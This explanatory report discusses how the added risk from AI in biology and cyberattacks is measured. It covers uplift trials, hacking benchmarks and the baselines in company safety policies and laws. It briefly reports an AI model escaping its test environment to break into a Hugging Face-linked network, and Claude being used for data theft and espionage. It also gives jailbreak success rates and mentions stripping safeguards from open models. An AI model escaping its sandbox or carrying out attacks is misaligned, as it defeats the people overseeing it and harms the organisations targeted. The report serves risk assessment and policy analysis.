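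Errors in these estimates matter more because the estimates are multiplied together. In Righetti's model, if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A trial that measured skill perfectly could therefore miss most of the added danger if AI also led more people to try.

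Others doubt that test results can yet support precise estimates. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that uncertain biological data, differences between environments and the role of tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that mostly discusses how far the tests are from estimating real-world risk.

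Larger trials would narrow the uncertainty about skill. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to estimate intent better than outside researchers, because police do not publicise every plot they stop. His example is ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some of the specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

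## Does AI make cyberattacks worse, and compared with which attackers?

Much of the argument about biology concerns what people can do with their hands. Someone who breaks into a computer network does nearly all of the work at a keyboard, so AI can assist an attacker or replace one. Four different comparisons can support a claim that AI makes cyberattacks worse:

| Comparison | What it would show about harm |
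|---|---|
| A beginner with AI and a beginner with existing hacking tools | Whether more people can attack |
| A professional with AI and one without it | Whether capable attackers work faster or reach better-protected targets |
| AI alone and professionals | Whether an attack still needs a skilled person, and what it costs without one |
| Attackers with AI and defenders with AI | Whether more attacks succeed |

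Only the comparison between attackers and defenders comes close to measuring harm itself, because the others leave out how the people under attack respond.

### Beginners who already have hacking tools

A beginner can do some damage without AI. Ready-made programs search networks for known weaknesses, and criminals rent out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A fair trial would let the group without AI use similar tools.

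In 2024, Meta tested 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of whom had experience attacking computer systems. They first attempted a hacking challenge with the internet alone, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Meta found no significant uplift for the beginners or the experts. But because everyone used AI second, practice may have made the model look better than it was, or tiredness may have made it look worse. The model was also far weaker than 2026 models.

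With better models, such a trial would mostly measure what the model can do alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that giving models ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, improved their performance in attacking a simulated network by up to 59%. It also reports that this required no particular skill from the operator, so a beginner could pay for the extra tokens. Once a model can carry out a whole attack from one instruction, a beginner who uses it does about as well as the model does alone. Tests of AI alone then also show how much it could help beginners, provided the model cooperates.

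OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in a test, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded independently of one another, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than this calculation suggests.

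Beginners can also download an open model and remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the best open models matched closed models from four to five months earlier on AISI's set of 70 hacking tasks. The open models were further behind at attacking whole simulated networks.

### Professionals who use AI

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from companies' accounts of their own work. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). However, no second team did the same work without AI, and the company got access to one of the models through a programme run by Anthropic, the model's developer.

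AISI's attempt to find weaknesses in its own computing environment shows why the gain may be smaller in practice. One model found a serious weakness for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. But when AI read the source code, only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important ones among its reports. AISI found this approach easy to set up, but it took more human time than any other.

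Suppose a model reports 50 possible flaws, of which five are real, and each takes an hour to check. A professional who checks them all spends ten hours per real flaw. The false reports matter less to a criminal, who needs only one flaw that works and may not care what breaks while trying the others. A study of professionals could therefore understate how much AI helps criminals.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed people using AI in a live hacking contest and compared them with AI agents working alone. It warns that people who delegate too much to AI may waste time on conclusions the model has invented.

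### AI against professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI and people on a real university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. The team, led from Stanford University, recruited ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find.

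Each tester received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues also ran several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs a changing team of others. They counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work. Each valid weakness earned points for its technical difficulty and severity.

| | Valid weaknesses found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
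| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Median professional | 6.5 | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, an older system, with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The one it did not beat had studied the network from outside before the official start, which may have helped. Its rank also depends on the scoring, which rewarded difficult break-ins more than ordinary security testing does. By number of valid weaknesses found, ARTEMIS came third, behind two people who found 13 each. The ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses, so ARTEMIS would look much less impressive against a whole team.

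The software around a model mattered as much as the choice of human baseline. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat half of the professionals, OpenAI's Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none. But on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS and CyAgent performed almost equally well with the same model, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. Anyone relying on the puzzles would have missed nearly all of the difference on a real network. Refusals also depended on the software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying model without any refusals.

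The professionals and the AI agents all had permission to attack, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the logs for problems. Unlike criminals, the attackers didn't have to hide. The study therefore compares how well people and AI find weaknesses, but gives little evidence of whether either could have robbed the university.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of some versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure does not cover every version, so it may not apply to the one that placed second. The human price is also uncertain, since $2,000 for ten hours is $200 an hour, not $60. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later ones are much better at this kind of work.

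### Contests and hours of expert work

Hacking contests provide many more human results to compare with AI. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into prepared systems to find hidden pieces of text. Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, added AI teams to two such contests in 2025. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. The AI systems could reliably solve problems that took the median human participant up to an hour.

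The human baseline in these contests is people who enjoy hacking puzzles, possibly including students as well as professionals. Some tests, including Cybench, instead rate a puzzle by how long the first team took to solve it. That is the fastest time among many teams, so a puzzle rated at two hours may take a typical team all day.

Rating tasks by how long an expert needs lets evaluators track progress over several years. AISI uses these ratings to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did significantly better than the trend predicted. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might achieve more.

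The human times are often estimates. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. In its paper, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours, but it gave a figure of 20 hours when it reported Mythos Preview's results. Measured progress also depends on whether steps or hours are counted. Before Mythos Preview, the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps represented only about 6 of the expert's 14 hours, or 43%.

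With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the difference between 14 and 20 hours moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about two and a half months. But it can change whether AI looks cheaper than a person. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, cost about $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert at British rates would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours, so Bowley concluded that people were still cheaper, assuming the expert would succeed every time. At the same rates, 20 hours would cost $2,500 to $3,800, which overlaps with the range for Mythos Preview, so it is no longer clear which is cheaper.

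### A hardened network for $168

AISI then built a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of a technical fault unrelated to the model. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

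| | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The "five hours" in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same help from OpenAI's service. The network had automatic defences but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker had already got inside, though the models still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

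The starting access makes the test less informative about how a break-in begins, but it is partly realistic, because some criminals specialise in getting into networks and selling that access to others. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. An intruder who can take over a network in 15 hours may set off an alarm in the first hour, and the test did not penalise the models for being noticed.

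Some coverage contrasted the fastest run's five hours with the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. Thesis9 points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one. Its detailed account of the test gives no time or cost for a human attacker. The design review doesn't provide a human baseline either, because the reviewers were checking plans and didn't try to break in.

The closest human comparison would be a professional penetration tester who had never seen the network and started with the same access. Even without such a test, we can compare costs. At the rates Bowley used, the $168 spent on using GPT-6.2 Astra buys between 53 and 81 minutes of an expert's time, so the model was cheaper unless a professional could take over Zero Energy within about 80 minutes. An expert who needed 14 hours, the lower estimate for the much easier Last Ones, would cost 10 to 16 times as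 much. The $168 doesn't include preparing the attack, but that would have to be very expensive to close the gap.

The result means different things for other attackers. Most beginners would presumably have failed at Zero Energy, so a beginner who obtained the model without its safeguards would gain a new ability. A government's hacking unit might have managed the attack without the model and would mainly save time. Such a unit often needs to stay hidden for months, which the test did not measure. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

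### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

Even when the baseline is an earlier AI model, the answer can differ between two parts of the same attack. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, which means using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described large improvements in both abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later and found good support for only one of those improvements.

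Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of how well models exploit flaws into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI says that sceptics who argued OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

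Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered the companies in its programme up to $100 million worth of free use, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more.

To measure what the new model added, one would have to know how many flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. Suppose the old model finds 10 flaws for every $1 million spent and the new one finds 12. If spending also rises from $1 million to $3 million, the number of flaws found rises from 10 to 36, an increase of 260%. The old model would have found 30 with the larger budget, so the new model finds only 20% more for the same money.

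The experience of the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides some evidence that older models were already good at finding software flaws. They had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview scanned it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But this is only one program, and there may have been few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

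Models have continued to improve since that review. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The same attack at a lower price

An attack can become more harmful without becoming more skilful. Lin and colleagues argue that contests between people and AI don't measure the most important marginal risk, which is that many capable agents can work at once, quickly and cheaply. Comparing one AI attempt with one expert attempt leaves out this risk.

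Suppose an attack takes a professional 14 hours at $150 an hour, or $2,100, and works one time in ten. A criminal who wants to make money will attack a company only if a success would bring in more than $21,000. If AI can carry out the same attack just as well for $168, the criminal will profit on average from attacking any company where a success would bring in more than $1,680.

Now suppose there are 1,000 large companies that would each lose $100,000 to a successful attack and 50,000 small ones that would each lose $5,000, and that the criminals receive whatever the companies lose. If criminals attack every company worth attacking once a year, the annual losses are:

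| | Large companies | Small companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals at $2,100 an attack | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| AI at $168 an attack | $10 million | $25 million | $35 million |

The total rises by 250%, although AI is no better than the professional and the large companies are no worse off. If we compared only AI's skill with the professional's, we would conclude that AI added nothing. The example also shows why the cost of an attack matters most to targets who were previously too poor to be worth attacking.

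The price of hiring a professional may understate how much has changed, because there are not enough skilled criminals to attack 50,000 companies at any price. AI removes that limit too. But after breaking in, criminals still have to negotiate with victims, collect the money and avoid arrest. If a gang can deal with only 200 victims a year, cheaper break-ins will not let it handle 5,000, though it may choose its victims more carefully.

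Cheap attacks also require access to a model that will carry them out. The $168 was for a model with its safeguards off, and open models, which anyone can modify, were further behind on simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did better on The Last Ones than any open model in The Decoder's report, could not complete Zero Energy. Criminals therefore probably cannot yet buy this attack at this price.

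### Defenders with AI

Companies under attack can use AI too, so measuring how much attackers have gained over the past can overstate the increase in harm. Defenders have some natural advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. AI companies have also given selected defenders early access to their strongest models, or access with fewer restrictions.

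Developers now fix far more software flaws than they used to. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Attackers can no longer use many of those flaws. But the number of repairs does not show how many flaws remain or how many organisations have installed the updates.

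Defenders have to be faster than attackers, so getting faster may not be enough. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital needed 20 days to install the repair, so the hospital was safe. If AI reduces the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital's to 10, the hospital is now exposed for 8 days despite halving its time. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

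Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He cites a saying by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try anything on someone else's network. A hospital that lets an agent change its own systems risks shutting down a ward, so managers have to approve the work and staff have to test it.

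This argument is strongest for organisations that are slow to install updates and weakest for large software companies, which can repair their own products quickly. AI could therefore make the best-defended networks safer while making the worst-defended ones less safe, and an average over all organisations would hide this difference.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have used AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations, succeeded against a few of them and left 80% to 90% of the work to Claude.

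Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds two cases. In July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into a network connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and wants the United States to invest more in AI for attack and defence, so it benefits if these cases appear serious.

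The cases differ in how much of the harm we can attribute to AI. In the Hugging Face incident, no human attacker was trying to break in, so there would have been no attack without the model. The spying campaign is much harder to judge, because Anthropic could see what Claude did but not what the group would have done without it. A state-backed group may well have had people who could attack the same organisations, in which case AI saved labour and perhaps let the group attack more targets. The lone criminal is less likely to have been able to attack 17 organisations without AI.

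Other victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, because an intruder's activity may look the same whether a person or a model is directing it. Unusual speed is a clue, but ordinary software has automated parts of attacks for decades. The known cases are therefore incomplete, and they probably overrepresent attackers who used a closely monitored commercial service compared with those who ran an open model on their own computers.

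Evidence about the overall number of attacks is mixed. In September 2026, Martin reported that attacks had not yet increased to match the record number of repairs, and in early November experts still had not seen a corresponding increase in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

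These reports do not necessarily conflict, because attacks that involve AI can increase without the total increasing. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month and the number that involve AI rises from 50 to 400. If attackers used AI for 350 attacks they would have carried out anyway, the total is still 1,000. If those 350 attacks would not otherwise have happened, the total rises to 1,350. Even if the total stays the same, AI could make more of the attacks succeed.

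The NCSC's description of the recent attacks fits the argument about cost better than the argument about skill. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their AI tools gave them no ability a typical threat actor would have lacked. It said they had become faster, more persistent and able to operate on a larger scale, at lower cost.

Criminals may have little reason to use AI for anything more advanced. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that they want easy money and can still make it by exploiting flaws that are years old. He had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job for them. Attacks could therefore become much more common even if attacks on unknown flaws did not, so the lack of an increase in those is weak evidence that AI has added little harm.

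## Which baselines do company safety policies and laws use?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A model can cross one even if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, because the policy may compare the model with older tools or a different group of people, or make no comparison. Most definitions of these thresholds are only a sentence or two long, so a few words can determine which evidence counts.

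OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each danger it tracks. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development for a model that reaches Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind revised its similar *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

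| Threshold | Whose abilities matter | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, High in AI research | OpenAI's own researchers | Those researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | The model acting alone | No stated people or date |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | No stated date |
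| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams of experts | The same teams with the best AI of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | People or groups with low to medium resources | No stated date |

### What the dates and groups change

OpenAI's biology threshold uses a pre-AI baseline, because its date, 2021, is before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The baseline includes the search engines, textbooks and laboratory videos available in 2021 but excludes chatbots, no matter how many people now use them.

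OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels don't cover a model that greatly helps trained virologists make a known weapon but doesn't help novices. To be rated High, a model has to enable novices to create a known biological or chemical threat. To be rated Critical, it has to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. This gap matters if experts benefit from AI before novices do. It has little effect at present, because OpenAI already rates its leading models High in biology, and the resulting safeguards also apply to experts.

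OpenAI rates a model High in AI research if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The fixed date matters because researchers keep adopting new AI tools. Suppose a researcher could finish 10 experiments a month in 2024, 18 with last year's model and 20 with a new one. The new model raises output by 100% over 2024 but only 11% over last year's model. If OpenAI always compared a model with the previous one, many small gains might add up to a large one without any single model reaching the threshold.

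Nobody can test today's models on the researchers of 2024, so OpenAI uses tasks with known human results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with 41 bugs from the company's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model's successor had reached High for AI research by November.

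Anthropic has separate thresholds for two kinds of user. For known weapons, it considers whether AI can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and then deploy it. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that people can create the threat with AI's help, but it covers only those with a relevant background. Anthropic's wording would include a physics graduate who wants to grow viruses, while OpenAI's may not, because a physics degree may not be a relevant background.

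For new weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, Anthropic describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It asks whether AI can replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. A footnote explains "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline includes some AI but stays the same as models improve. GPT-4 therefore counts as already available under this threshold, but not under OpenAI's.

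Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly improvement would become 81-fold (9 × 9). This second test uses the past speed of a whole field as its baseline, rather than any individual's performance.

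Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is the closest of the three to a direct question about marginal risk, so it is the hardest to answer from an uplift trial, which measures only an attacker's chance of success.

The company's previous framework, from February 2025, had a more concrete test for serious cyberattacks, based on whether AI cut their cost or the resources they needed by a factor of ten. The earlier example of an attack whose price fell from $2,100 to $168, a factor of 12.5, would have been enough, even though the AI was no more skilled than the professional.

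### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its *Preparedness Framework*. One of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

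OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical thresholds.

The plans may leave the baselines unchanged. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the change, covers monitoring models, aligning them with human intentions and securing the computers used to train them. It does not propose a new comparison group or a date to replace 2021.

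### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are about targets. A High model removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A Critical model meets at least one of these conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them.
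- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with new safeguards.

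Part of the evidence came from automated tests. One test requires a model to write working attacks on known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of the answers. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra far outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

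OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work but could not give the model any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

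These tests are strong evidence that Astra can work without human help, but weaker evidence about "many" systems, because OpenAI's experts reported on only two. The testing company Irregular also saw Astra succeed in attacks on mobile phones and cloud databases, but not on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These results need not contradict OpenAI's rating. The framework does not define "hardened" or say how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence as a whole was enough.

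None of this required a comparison with people, and OpenAI mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke into one. That shows how fast the models are improving, but not how Astra compares with existing attackers.

If a team of specialists would need six weeks to break into the same browser, Astra did six weeks of their work in 41 hours. If the specialists would also need 41 hours, the main change would be that many more people could afford such an attack. Astra would be Critical in both cases, although the added harm could be very different.

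A threshold without a human comparison has practical advantages. OpenAI can apply it without testing a government's hackers, and a model's rating does not fall because attackers have become more skilled. But we can't tell from the rating alone how many more attacks would succeed if the model were released.

OpenAI does consider human attackers in two other parts of its process. Its framework covers a type of danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same threat actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. By that definition, an attack that experts could already carry out may still be new if AI makes it much cheaper. When planning Astra's safeguards, OpenAI also considered how much the model would reduce the expertise, time and money that both small groups and well-resourced attackers need. Its scenarios included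 a self-spreading attack on a common system and a major intrusion into international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in damage.

In biology, OpenAI has also used existing software as a baseline. To test for Critical ability, it compared DNA sequences designed by Astra with those from a free program called Ledidi. A survey of 20 experts helped OpenAI set the warning level at a 90% win rate for the model, and Astra won 11%. The test did not measure how well the experts could design sequences themselves. OpenAI has retired it, partly because another program, rather than a laboratory test, determined which design was better.

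### Information that is already public

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

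One of the risks covered by the California law is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, so it applies whether the person receiving it is a beginner or a professor.

The law exempts information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large, general-purpose AI model behind chatbots. Information in a textbook is exempt, even if the book came out last week, but information available only from a rival company's chatbot is not. The baseline therefore changes as people publish more, but not as other AI models spread. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a website, because the source could be the website or the model.

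The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test, based on whether a developer's actions were a substantial factor in the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that bring it close to California's law, so the California exception is probably the better guide to how New York will treat public information.

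The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This comparison determines which models the duties cover, but does not measure how much risk those models add. To assess that risk, companies can follow the EU's code of practice of July 2025, under which they consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage such actors could do. The code lists human uplift studies among the possible methods, but companies choose the participants, their tools and the date of the baseline.

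The code is more specific about comparisons between models. A company can avoid some requirements, such as testing by independent evaluators, if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" whose risks the company has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests and must not create materially different dangers. This comparison determines how much testing the company must do, and it doesn't include a human baseline.

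OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, turns the Californian and European rules into thresholds and explains how the company complies with them. OpenAI still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. For weapons, a model is in the lowest tier if it offers little beyond public information or search engines, or gives experts only minor help. The middle tier considers how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

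The lowest tier's baseline has no date, so that tier can overlap with the middle one. Search engines now write AI summaries of their results. A model only slightly better than a 2026 search engine would belong in the lowest tier, but it might also belong in the middle tier because it might help novices far more than anything available in 2021.

The governance framework also refers to specific groups of people where the older document does not. In its middle tier for cyberattacks, AI gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". Its tiers for loss of control range from a model that falls short of human experts at complex work to one that surpasses the best of them. These tiers apply human baselines to an AI system that acts on its own and is itself the potential attacker.

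### One trial under several thresholds

Active Site's laboratory trial is a good test of how much these differences matter. It found that beginners with mid-2025 AI models did not do significantly better than beginners with only the 2025 internet.

The trial comes closest to answering OpenAI's question about public information and search engines, because the comparison group used those sources without AI summaries. The result supports placing those models in the lowest tier, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

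It is much less useful for California's exception, which depends on whether the information is public, not on how well people use it. Suppose a chatbot combines 40 facts from 40 scientific papers into one clear plan. Beginners might do far better with the plan than with a search engine, although every fact in it was public. A court would have to decide whether the 40 papers are a "substantially similar form" of the plan. Beginners might also gain nothing from information that was not public, because they lacked the manual skill to use it. Lawyers would learn more by comparing the model's answers with the published literature.

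For the test with 2021 tools, the trial has the right kind of people but the wrong internet. Suppose beginners would succeed at these rates:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet of 2021 | 3% | 6% |
| Internet of 2025 | 6% | 6% |

In this example, new videos have taught beginners what the model would have taught them. The model adds nothing in 2025 but doubles the success rate of beginners who have only the tools of 2021. Active Site's trial could measure only the bottom row. The internet may have hardly improved since 2021 for beginners learning basic laboratory skills, in which case the top row would look much like the bottom one. Researchers could test this by blocking everything published after 2021 for both groups.

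The decision also depends on whether OpenAI requires evidence that a model has crossed a threshold or evidence that it has not. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Under that rule, a finding of "no significant gain" from such a small trial would not clear the model. If OpenAI required evidence of danger, the same finding would leave the model below the threshold. In either case, OpenAI would need other evidence that novices who succeed with a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory could create a real threat.

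The trial provides almost no evidence about whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold for expert teams. Suppose such a team has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon with the AI of 2023, a 30% chance if it also recruits a world-leading specialist, and a 28% chance with a new model and no specialist. The new model then adds 23 percentage points, which is 92% of the 25 points the specialist would add. Beginners might gain nothing from the same model, because they would lack the laboratory and training to act on its advice. To estimate the three probabilities, researchers would have to test expert teams on a harmless substitute task. Some teams would use only the AI of 2023, some would also have a specialist, and some would use the new model without a specialist.

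## Should the baseline be the world before AI or the AI already available?

If a safety policy gives no date for its baseline, a company can include the AI models already on the market in that baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen compare this post-AI baseline with a pre-AI one, which counts only older tools.

The inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found among developers can also exist within a single policy. To decide whether a model is dangerous in biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI has its advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough. A model can therefore count as dangerous compared with 2021 and still need less protection because of what competitors have released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing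 Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the leading developers' industry body, describes a similar mix of baselines in Anthropic's policy at the time.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a company may release a model only if it raises some risk by no more than 10% above its level after the previous release. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by another 5%, they all pass, but the risk ends at 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times its original level.

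| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
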